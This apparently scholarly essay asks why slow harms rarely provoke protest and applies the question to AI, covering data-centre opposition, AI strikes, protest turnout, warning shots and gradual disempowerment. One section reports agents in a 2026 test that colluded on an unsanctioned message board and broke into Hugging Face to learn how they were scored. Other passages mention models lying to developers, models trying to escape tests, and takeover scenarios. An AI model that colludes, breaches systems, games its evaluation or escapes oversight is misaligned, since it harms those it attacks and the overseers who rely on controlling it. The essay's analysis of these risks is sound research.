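People may also stop noticing a harm because they forget what things were like before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly (1995) called this "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal, so a century-long decline never looks very large to anyone.

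*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) suggests that baselines can shift much faster for weather. The researchers analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016, comparing the number of posts about weather in each county each week with the temperature there that week and in earlier years. People commented more on temperatures that were unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded with repetition. In the coldest quarter of the data, unusual cold no longer prompted extra posts after it had recurred for more than five years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between two and eight years earlier.

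People seem not to have adapted to extreme temperatures, even though they stopped remarking on them. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather, and found that extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after the remarks had stopped.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century under a scenario of very high emissions. The warming is very large compared with the climate of 1981 to 2010, but the average year is only slightly warm compared with what people would remember, and 26 percent of years would seem cooler than usual.

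The study does not show that people stop worrying about climate change. Popular Science's *Like a boiling frog, humans quickly normalize extreme temperatures* points out that the study did not measure beliefs about the climate, which people also take from scientists and political parties. Someone may find a hot October unremarkable and still march because of what they have read. The finding matters most for harms that people can learn about only from experience.

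How people learn about a gradual change also affects how large it seems. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. In the main one, participants saw either a fictional town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake had frozen each year, with equivalent trends in both. Those who saw the lake record thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect.

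*Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account by members of the research team, traces the idea to Princeton, New Jersey, where residents could no longer skate on the local lake. A further experiment with about 400 people suggests that the yes-or-no record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. Viewers were more likely to see a turning point in it, and they agreed more about when it came. That agreement could help organizers, because people who place the change in the same year have a common starting point for complaint. The researchers leave the effect on action to future work, and the Ohio letters and the climate-message experiments give reason not to assume there is one.

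### Erosion by small steps

A government that wants to take something away can deliberately exploit shifting baselines. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding* (2023), Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato model how a leader might weaken democracy and become more popular, even if most citizens value democracy and dislike what he does. In their model, people judge a leader partly by comparing what he does with what they expected. When he first challenges a democratic norm, he lowers their expectations, so if he then goes less far than they feared, they feel relieved and give him credit.

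A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can work. Citizens rate the health of their democracy at 10. The president then attacks the courts, and citizens think he is equally likely to stop after a minor change, which would leave democracy at 8, or to take the courts over, which would leave it at 4. So they expect 6. He stops at 8, which is 2 better than they expected. If his approval equals the final level plus 1.5 times this surprise, it is 8 + 1.5 × 2 = 11. If he had left the courts alone, there would have been no surprise and his approval would have been 10.

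The tactic depends on uncertainty. If citizens had been sure that the president would stop at 8, they would have felt no relief, and his approval would have been 8. Grillo and Prato likewise conclude that the mechanism works only when people are unsure enough about what the leader wants. In this example, the president also gains only if citizens give the surprise more weight than the level itself. If they come to regard 8 as normal, he could use the same tactic again from there.

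The model shows that gradual erosion can win support from people who oppose it, but not how often this happens. It also concerns approval rather than protest, and a minority that strongly disapproves may still protest in large numbers.

### Clear lines

Barry Weingast's (1997) *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* offers a different reason why small steps are hard to resist. In his model, a ruler depends on two groups of citizens. If both resist an abuse, it fails. If only one does, the abuse succeeds and that group is worse off for resisting. Each group therefore wants to resist only if it expects the other to, but the groups may disagree about which acts are abuses. The ruler can also favour one group while exploiting the other.

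Suppose the government takes land from two villages, upper and lower. A village loses 1 by marching, and only a joint march can save the land. If the land is worth 3 to each village, the upper village should march when it thinks the lower one's chance of joining is above 1/3. If the land is worth only 1.2, that chance must be above 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. If it is worth less than 1, neither village should march even if it is certain the other will. The government could therefore take all the land without provoking a march by taking it in small enough pieces.

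A clear line helps in two ways. If a law or a well-known custom forbids flooding any field below the church, each village can be more confident that the other will react when the water crosses that point. The villages also take the first flooded field as a sign of what will follow, so they weigh the burden of marching against the value of the whole valley rather than one field. Weingast argues that constitutions can protect citizens in this way if they state when people should resist as well as what rulers may not do. He treats each group as a single decision-maker, but a clear line does not remove the temptation to free-ride within a village.

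Elections provide such a line in many countries. Almeida writes that when a government takes away voting rights, it instantly puts a large part of the population in the same position. He cites Dawn Brancati's count of 310 major protests in 92 countries between 1989 and 2011 that demanded or defended democratic elections. The count includes protests for new rights as well as protests against losing old ones.

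People who have protested against a large threat sometimes also protest against a small part of it. In January 2023, Israel's government announced a package of changes that would have weakened the courts, and hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated over the following months. The government paused the package in March, then went ahead with only one piece, a limit on judges' power to strike down government decisions as unreasonable. That piece also drew enormous protests, presumably because people had already seen the whole plan. It passed in July, but the Supreme Court later struck it down.

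### The climate movement

Climate change is close to the hardest case for mobilization. It develops over decades, has millions of contributors, and will do much of its harm to people not yet born. Even so, the climate movement could hold events in most countries by 2009, according to Almeida. During a week of climate strikes in September 2019, organizers counted about 7.6 million participants worldwide. Although only about one person in a thousand took part, the strikes were among the largest coordinated protests in history, and they show that a slow harm can mobilize people.

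Those strikes came late, more than thirty years after the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun. By the time of the strikes, scientists had measured and publicized the harm in detail, which nobody has done for most slow losses.

The strikes also relied on dates, which gave people specific occasions to protest a gradual harm. Greta Thunberg, then 15, began her protest outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, three weeks before a general election and after a summer of heat and forest fires. That October, the UN's climate panel reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require deep cuts in emissions by 2030, and campaigners turned this into a warning that the world had twelve years left. The organizers of the September 2019 strikes timed them around a UN climate summit in New York, as other organizers had done with the large march there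 in 2014.

### Turning a slow harm into an event

Almeida suggests that slow threats, such as gradual pollution or growing authoritarianism, are more likely to produce movements when activists persuade people that a sustained campaign is the best remedy. Organizers often do this by finding or creating a moment when people can act.

At Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, a company had buried some 20,000 tons of chemical waste by the early 1950s, and builders then put up a school and houses around it. Residents complained of smells and seeping chemicals for years. In 1978, newspapers reported on the dump, and Lois Gibbs, whose son had fallen ill, began collecting signatures to close the school. That August, the state declared a health emergency and advised pregnant women and children under two to leave the area nearest the waste. The declaration alerted everyone to the danger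 at once, although the contamination was no worse than it had been the day before. Families farther from the dump, who were not offered a move at first, kept campaigning until the federal government agreed in 1980 to relocate them.

Officials at Love Canal confirmed what residents suspected, while powerful outsiders kept people in Flammable confused. That may be the most important difference between the two places. Many Love Canal families also owned their homes and stood to lose their savings, and antinuclear and environmental groups in the United States had already shown people how to campaign.

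A proposed law can also tie a long-standing insecurity to a particular moment. Undocumented immigrants in the United States had lived with the risk of deportation for decades before the 2006 bill gave them and their supporters something specific to defeat. Germans worried about radiation likewise had a specific target at Wackersdorf, where they could march to the site and try to stop construction.

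A single victim can make a statistical harm, such as the many lives air pollution shortens in Britain, easier to see. Ella Kissi-Debrah, a nine-year-old who lived near a busy London road, died after an asthma attack in 2013. Her mother campaigned for a new inquest, and in 2020 a coroner listed air pollution among the causes of Ella's death. The ruling gave campaigners an official finding about a particular child, and it led to proposals for clean-air laws rather than mass protest.

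A court can hold a specific party responsible for a slow harm and set a deadline for action. The Dutch environmental group Urgenda sued the state on behalf of itself and 886 citizens, and in 2019 the country's Supreme Court confirmed that the state had to cut emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. But a lawsuit needs only lawyers and a few plaintiffs, so it may reduce the harm without mobilizing many people. Supporters who trust the courts may also feel less need to march.

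### Prevention or delay

Ethnographies of quiet settlements cannot show whether slow harm delays protest or prevents it, because a community that has been quiet for thirty years may still protest later. Researchers could test this by choosing polluted places from health or emissions records and following them for decades. If slow harm only delays protest, gradually polluted places should eventually be as likely to have protested as places that had accidents.

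The cases of late protest suggest that slow harms delay mobilization rather than prevent it. Love Canal residents organized about 25 years after the dumping ended, and climate protest grew as the evidence improved and there were more dates to organize around. But people who don't protest at first can also come to accept the harm. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared opinion on nuclear power in eight countries with how successfully each country limited it. The second and third columns below show the percentage of people who found its risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The last column shows how much of the nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 each country had reached by 1988.

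| Country | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 | Share of plan reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |

(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.)

Opposition fell only in the two countries that built more than they had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak infer that people who could not stop nuclear power came to see it as less of a problem. French opinion had been more hostile than Danish or Italian opinion in 1978, so earlier attitudes do not explain the pattern. But a comparison of eight countries cannot show whether opinion or policy changed first. Italy also fits the explanation poorly, because its voters rejected nuclear power in a referendum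 in November 1987, before the government abandoned its programme.

If the inference is right, a slow harm that people cannot change may eventually stop being a grievance, so they may never mobilize against it. Mobilization can also come too late if the damage is already irreversible, as with lead in a child's blood, or fail to happen if the harm weakens people's ability to act. Polluted air leaves a town's cooperative and courts in place, so its residents can still organize later. The erosion of democracy may not leave such institutions intact, and gradual disempowerment by AI raises the same worry, because people could slowly lose the influence they would need to resist.

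## What AI has mobilized people against so far

AI already threatens people in more immediate ways than a slow loss of influence. A company may want to build a data centre beside their homes, an employer may replace them with software, or, as some AI researchers warn, developers may lose control of the systems they build. People have responded to all three threats, but loss of control, the most catastrophic, has not drawn the largest response.

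### Data centres

People have mobilized against the data centres where AI models are trained and run. Data Center Watch is a tracking project that sells reports on the political risks of data centres. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects in the first three months of the year. These were worth about $130 billion in total, roughly as much as those in all of 2025. Over the same three months, the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, covering 49 states, according to Fortune (2026).

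The pace then slowed. Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimated $64 billion in halted investment. That estimate may not be comparable with the earlier ones, since a count of cancellations would leave out projects that were only delayed. Opposition clearly remained strong all year, but it is hard to tell whether it kept growing after the spring.

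Politicians responded quickly. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of passing the country's first statewide ban. By late September, New York had begun a moratorium on new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind, and Cleveland's city council had approved a temporary pause (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

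None of these figures is a count of people, so they share the weakness that Biggs found in counts of protest events. If companies had proposed more data centres, the number of groups would also have risen, even if residents were no angrier than before. Developers sometimes drop a project because they cannot get enough electricity or find a customer, and opponents may then get credit for stopping it. Boudet found that many gas terminals failed without any mobilization. The figures also leave out communities that faced a proposal and did nothing.

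Many opponents are also worried about things other than AI. One resident quoted by Fortune complained that electricity customers, not developers, would pay for improvements to the grid. In north Devon, England, residents are fighting a data centre and battery site near Great Torrington. A farmer and local councillor there told Socialist Worker that she was concerned about water after a severe drought (Murden, 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). People with these concerns might have opposed other large users of electricity or water, such as a bottling plant, just as strongly.

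### Whether a site and a date explain it

Unlike slow harms, a proposed data centre has an address, a developer to blame, and usually a hearing or vote at which officials could reject it. The officials are often local, so a few hundred angry voters can frighten them. Free riding is also less tempting at a small local meeting than at a march in the capital. A campaigner in Great Torrington said hundreds of people had come to public meetings. A national march against AI in London later drew about as many.

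But a named site and a date cannot fully explain why people protest. All 20 communities that McAdam and Boudet studied faced a specific project awaiting a decision, and at least 15 of them had no protests.

One difference may be that residents expect to gain less from a data centre. Some of those communities welcomed a gas terminal for the jobs, but a data centre employs few people once it is built. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a national figure for opposition, although most of the people polled presumably had no data centre project nearby.

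Residents may also have become more confident of winning. Data Center Watch thinks communities have learned an opposition "playbook" from one another, much as opponents of chemical plants in China copied earlier protests in other cities. When one town stops a project, other towns have more reason to think they can do the same. If this is why opposition doubled in three months, opportunity contributed as well as threat, because the data centres were no more harmful than before but seemed easier to stop.

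The September briefing also reports that some governments are restricting data centres before any developer has proposed one. People in those places have no local site or hearing to protest at, so they, or at least their officials, must be reacting to events elsewhere. Researchers could separate the two explanations by following counties where developers are likely to build. If opposition groups form mainly after a company names a site, the site matters most, but if they form after a neighbouring county defeats a project, that example probably matters more.

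### Strikes over AI

Losing a job is a more personal threat than living near a data centre, and it could affect many more people. Huck's October 2026 article *The people fighting back against an AI future* cites an estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers. But the best-known strikes over AI have come from a few unionized trades.

About 11,500 American film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023. They wanted limits on AI, and the studios at first offered only annual meetings about technology. The final contract barred studios from requiring writers to use AI and from treating its output as source material. Film and television actors also struck that year, and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves. Video game performers struck from July 2024 to July 2025, mainly over AI. In October 2024, some 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts stopped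 work for three days over pay and automation, though they were more worried about automated cranes than about AI models.

A union contract expires on a known date and a named employer can agree to change it, so it gives workers roughly what a planning hearing gives neighbours, a deadline and someone who can grant their demands. The unions already had members and strike funds. They could also discipline members who kept working, the kind of separate penalty that Olson thought large groups needed. The writers and actors were also asking for higher pay, so their strikes do not show that the threat from AI alone would have brought them out.

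Most workers who might lose their jobs to AI have no such contract, and many will leave their workplace before they can organize. Huck reports that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees, more than a quarter of its workforce. Nearly all the defenders in Snijder and colleagues' experiment left when leaving was free, and a buyout even pays people to leave. Those who remain may disagree about whom to blame. When Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts while its profits soared, employees could have blamed AI, the bank's managers or its shareholders.

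### Telling workers about automation

*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the United States that tested whether workers make new political demands once they learn about the risk from automation. Baobao Zhang told some workers how automation had already affected employment and what experts expected it to do next. The information convinced people that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade, or increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for the disruption.

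Anil Menon and Zhang (2025) found a similar result for a newer technology in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* They told American adults that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. People who read about earlier dates were slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but their support for government responses, such as retraining or a basic income, hardly changed.

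Workers may accept that automation is a threat but expect it to affect other people. In a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, about two thirds of Americans thought that robots and computers would probably or definitely do much of the work humans do within 50 years, but 80 percent of workers expected their own jobs to still exist in their current form. That confidence may be fading. Huck cites a survey in which 35 percent of graduates said AI threatened their career prospects.

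The experiments may also have measured support for the wrong demands. Someone who fears automation might want the government to slow the technology down rather than pay for retraining. In Spain, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2022) found that people who worried about technological change were more likely to favour slowing it, though this correlation does not show that the worry caused the preference.

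Reading a paragraph about automation is also different from receiving a redundancy notice, so these experiments don't rule out a strong reaction to actual layoffs. They are better evidence that campaigners will gain little just by warning workers. Levine and Kline's climate experiments also suggest that warnings alone achieve little.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) METR, an independent evaluation group, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in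 a "warning shot", a common term for an AI incident that reveals a danger while there is still time to respond.

Like the accident at Three Mile Island, the break-in was sudden and had an obvious culprit. But it did not force anyone to leave home, and it had no noticeable effect on most people's lives.

The clearest surge of support for campaigners came later, in September. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people joined Pause AI UK within days. The group wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI. Its director, Joseph Miller, said that only he and one other person took part in its first protest, in 2023.

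Miller credited the surge to a warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. On 8 September, Coxon accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The following week, campaigners took that figure to Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026).

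The timing of the surge fits Miller's explanation better than it fits the break-in alone. But Foot mentions news stories about rogue agents alongside the warnings, and people may have taken the warnings seriously only because they had heard about the agents. A good deal else happened in the same weeks. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page, lists several other events:

- On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.
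- On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models.
- On 14 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that people could lose control of the future to AI.

Scholars on both sides of the older dispute could cite these events as support. Coxon's resignation made people aware of an existing danger, as the emergency declaration did at Love Canal, and Jasper and Poulsen would probably call it a moral shock. But the resignation also revealed a division within the industry, and the bill gave campaigners allies in Congress, both of which opportunity theorists count as openings.

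### Lawsuits and bills

Officials also acted. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three major congressional proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law by early December.

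California's suit is about the break-in, so the incident led to that response. Its role in the bills is less clear, because legislators were also hearing from alarmed researchers and facing midterm elections in November. Neither response shows that the public had mobilized, since officials can sue a company or introduce a bill without pressure from constituents. If Meyer is right that people protest less when officials take up their cause, some worried people may have felt less need to march.

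### How many people came

Street protests against AI had begun before the break-in. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched past the London offices of several AI companies, according to PauseAI (2026), which helped organize the march and called it the largest protest ever to focus on AI. The marchers had varied aims. A PauseAI leader quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* told the crowd that they did not agree on everything, and listed safety, labour, democracy and art among their concerns.

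The main American action was a walkout on 20 October in 50 cities and college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded the organizer, Irreplaceable, only two months earlier. Its 18 partners included the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United, all of which had mobilized people before.

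On 21 November, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally. Mills (2026) puts attendance at around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article on an AI news site. That figure is less certain than the others because no major news organization appears to have confirmed it. Mills and Murden agree that hundreds of people joined the March Against the Machines in London on 5 December.

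| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March past AI offices, London | More than 300 | PauseAI |
| 20 October | Walkout at OpenAI's office, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally | Around 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds | Murden |

If the November figure is right, PauseAI's rally was about three times as large as the march in February. The July incident could explain the increase, but so could the September warnings or the steady growth that Miller says the group had seen for three years.

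The December march is weak evidence of concern about losing control of AI. The main organizer's invitation, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers misinformation, surveillance, the environment, data centres and the power of technology companies. A group of 35 came by coach from north Devon to oppose the data centre near Great Torrington. In San Francisco, some signs were also about data centres' water use. Protests about AI in general therefore seem to draw part of their turnout from the more local threats.

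### Worry and turnout

Far more people worry about AI than protest against it. An AP-NORC poll found in October 2026 that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. The country has about 270 million adults, so that is at least 135 million people. Even if the walkout that month had drawn 1,000 people in each of its 50 locations, only about one in 2,700 of those worried adults would have taken part. If every location had drawn two dozen, as San Francisco did, the figure would be about one in 110,000.

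Much of this worry predates the break-in. In 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and only 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. These polls and the AP-NORC poll asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the July incident changed anyone's mind. But for years, most people who already thought AI was moving too fast had not protested.

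Fear of repression probably doesn't keep many people away from these protests. Police had reported no arrests at the December march by mid-afternoon, and people who protest outside an office in San Francisco are unlikely to be beaten. Free riding is a better explanation, because people who marched would be no safer from extinction than people who stayed home, as with the flood in the dam town.

Many people may also doubt that marching would work. A town can block a data centre at a single council meeting, but a freeze on AI would need Congress to act, and probably other governments too. The most consistently successful climate message in Goldwert and colleagues' research described campaigns that had won, and opponents of advanced AI have few such victories to describe.

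The walkout may have done badly for more ordinary reasons. It took place on a Tuesday, two weeks before the midterm elections and three days after the fourth "No Kings" protests, so many of the people most likely to come had just spent a Saturday marching or were busy campaigning. Irreplaceable promoted the walkout by invoking the rally of 12 June 1982, when about a million people gathered in Central Park to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. That rally was on a Saturday and followed more than two years of organizing.

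It is also not unusual for support to shrink when people are asked for more than a signature. At most one in 20 of the people who joined Pause AI UK in September came to the November rally. This assumes that "tens of thousands" joined means 20,000, the lowest possible figure, and that everyone at the rally was one of them. Most people around Three Mile Island who opposed restarting the reactor did not join a group, even though people there had far more direct experience of the danger.

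## Whether a visible AI threat would rouse opposition that gradual harm would not

Opponents of advanced AI have many more sympathizers than marchers. Some people who worry about AI expect a warning shot to turn private worry into mass opposition. Others fear that AI will take over work and decisions so gradually that people never find a moment to resist. These views are compatible because both assume that people react to sudden harms and put up with slow ones. The nuclear accidents and the climate strikes suggest that this assumption is only partly right.

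### The case that a disaster would galvanize people

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* (lc, 2022), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, is one of the most direct defences of the warning-shot view. It responds to people who argue that an AI disaster would not make governments control AI, because millions of deaths from COVID-19 did not make them prepare properly for the next pandemic.

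lc thinks Three Mile Island is a better comparison. The accident did not conclusively kill anyone, yet in lc's account it led to rules so strict that new American reactors stopped making economic sense. Most people regard a pandemic as a natural event and have nobody to punish for it, whereas a nuclear plant or an AI system has an owner. If journalists could pin millions of deaths on a large technology company, lc would expect "a near shutdown of AI research". The rules might be clumsy, but they would still be expensive enough to slow developers down.

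The computer scientist Stuart Russell recalls in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the head of a leading AI company did not expect governments to step in until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and considered such a disaster the best case. Russell told NDTV that this was because it "would get governments to regulate".

The argument that people mobilize more readily when they can blame someone has good support. Javeline found more protest among Russians owed wages who could name a culprit, and Bergstrand found that people react more strongly to harm that somebody causes. The history of nuclear power supports it less well. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before the Three Mile Island accident, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident probably hastened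 the decline.

Regulation is also different from mass mobilization. Most people around Three Mile Island who opposed restarting the reactor never joined a group, and Chernobyl produced a surge of protest in West Germany but not in France. An AI disaster of that size would probably draw large protests in countries where opponents had already organized and had something nearby to stop. Elsewhere, officials might act without much pressure from protesters, or not act at all.

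### How people could waste a warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, but they advise against waiting for a disaster to prompt it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that AI models have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments. The response was "a collective shrug", although people had once predicted that such behaviour would alarm the world.

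They think this is because each incident happened in the least worrying way possible. A model misbehaved only some of the time, in an artificial test, and might have been playing a role. When a later model behaves slightly worse, that is no longer news. This resembles the shifting baselines that Moore and colleagues found in remarks about the weather.

People may also blame a disaster on something other than AI development. Suppose a terrorist uses an AI model to design a disease that kills a large part of the population. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI companies to reply that the real danger was the terrorist, and that the world urgently needs better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could also argue for building more advanced AI on the grounds that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

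The public might not learn whether an AI had caused a disaster. In a comment on *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, Donald Hobson imagines a nuclear warhead going off in a city. Some experts blame an AI system that broke into the controls, while others suspect human hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later there is fairly convincing evidence against the AI, but experts still disagree and the explosion is no longer news. Much smaller incidents already divide commentators. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, called the reaction a panic that spread the industry's own story about how powerful its agents are.

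Even people who agree about the cause may draw opposite conclusions. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on lc's post, finds it entirely plausible that a warning shot would hasten the arrival of dangerous AI. Similarly, the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 frightened Americans, and their government responded by founding NASA and spending much more on rockets.

Finally, a warning may come too late to help. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of defeating humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a much weaker system and be easier to dismiss. lc shares part of this worry and doubts that an AI influential enough to kill millions would stop there.

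These replies show only that a warning could fail. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a minor AI catastrophe could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were ready to use it. They cite the American invasion of Iraq. Some officials wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they used the attacks to justify doing so, although Iraq had not carried them out. Walsh similarly wrote that protest groups form more easily if an organized ideology is already available. Much of the disagreement about warning shots is therefore about how well campaigners and officials will have prepared, which nobody can infer from the size of the disaster.

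### Losing influence by degrees

The best-known accounts of slow harm from AI do not predict that people will stay quiet. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop training models on human feedback, expects resistance but thinks it will be misdirected.

His scenario, in *What failure looks like* (2019), starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it is much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure. A force that uses it to cut reported crime may end up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and giving citizens a false sense of security. The same problem arises when companies pursue profits, investors pursue paper wealth and legislators try to look as if they are solving problems.

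For a while, people notice these failures and correct them. As the systems become more complicated, this becomes too difficult, so people give the job to AI as well, which also pursues something measurable. Many citizens sense that something has gone wrong. Christiano thinks there may be large populist movements for reform, but that they generally "won't be well-directed". Educated opinion is divided because people really are getting richer and because the growing influence of AI looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. A country that slows AI down falls behind its rivals. Most people may never agree at any one time that things have gone badly wrong.

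The second half of the scenario adds a sudden ending. Training may produce some AI systems that seek influence, because such systems can gain it by doing well in training. Occasionally one fails badly, but if developers are good at fixing small failures, the public may never see a medium-sized one. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures in many automated systems at once. This event is unmistakable, but it comes too late for people to respond and regain control.

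*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why even a well-directed movement might lack power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to function. Employers need workers, businesses need customers who earn wages, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Labour has received about 60 percent of American output for more than a century.

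If AI does the work more cheaply, this need disappears, and people lose several kinds of leverage with it:

- A strike works because the employer loses money while nobody is working. The film and television writers could hold out for limits on AI in 2023 because the studios still needed scripts from them. A studio with software that wrote acceptable scripts could simply wait.
- Votes keep their legal force, but a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less.
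- Protest works partly because police and soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd. Machines would not refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government break up a movement before it grew.

The losses also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings in more profit. If the government taxes those profits and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on, but they depend on a government that no longer needs them. This can happen without any AI system planning it, because each employer and official is only responding to competition.

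Prosperity may hide the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers would have the most leverage while their wages were rising and they felt little need to use it. Kulveit and colleagues answer "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, but they also argue that people can still intervene. The claim that gradual harm would never cause resistance goes further than either of its best-known sources.

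### Dependence and divided interests

Christiano expects dependence on AI to become irreversible at some point. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems would together be powerful enough to stop anyone who tried to reverse it.

Politics could make restraint difficult much earlier. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that as people come to rely on AI at work and at home, they see more clearly what they would immediately lose if it were restrained. Many people may also support further development because AI does dangerous jobs, contributes to medicine or keeps them company. Job losses and misuse could offset this support.

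AI's benefits also divide the people it harms. A clerk who loses her job to AI may use it every evening to help her children with their homework, and her pension fund may own shares in the company that built it. The dam town would be similarly divided if the reservoir flooded the fields but also supplied electricity to every house in the valley. Some farmers would still march, but others would ask for compensation or a share in the power station. Residents of several communities that McAdam and Boudet studied made a similar judgement when they welcomed a gas terminal.

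*The Closing Window* suggests reducing this conflict by restricting the development of new systems while letting people keep using the ones they have. A movement with that aim would not have to ask its supporters to give anything up, but it would have less to offer workers whom existing systems had already replaced.

### Published replies

Wiblin challenged the economic part of the argument when he interviewed David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. If people own all the AI systems, he objected, the profits go to people, who should then be richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud agreed that it was worth trying to set up such protections. But somebody has to enforce ownership. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting out with most of the wealth. The objection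 also assumes that people own AI in roughly equal shares. If a few people own most of it, many others have lost their wages and gained nothing, which is a much more familiar reason for revolt.

The fullest reply comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), whose *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. They describe many feedback loops that increase AI's influence, but none in which people notice the change and push back. Jedlička expects the people who depend on the AI industry for a living and the people it displaces to form hostile political blocs. He also expects many of the displaced to be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier victims of automation. Because people act on their interpretation of events, he thinks whether the public blames AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused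 them.

Jedlička also argues that the reaction could come before the harm. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which merely expecting superhuman AI changes society enough to redirect how people develop or govern it. Predicting a catastrophe could then prevent it, by frightening people into action while they still have power.

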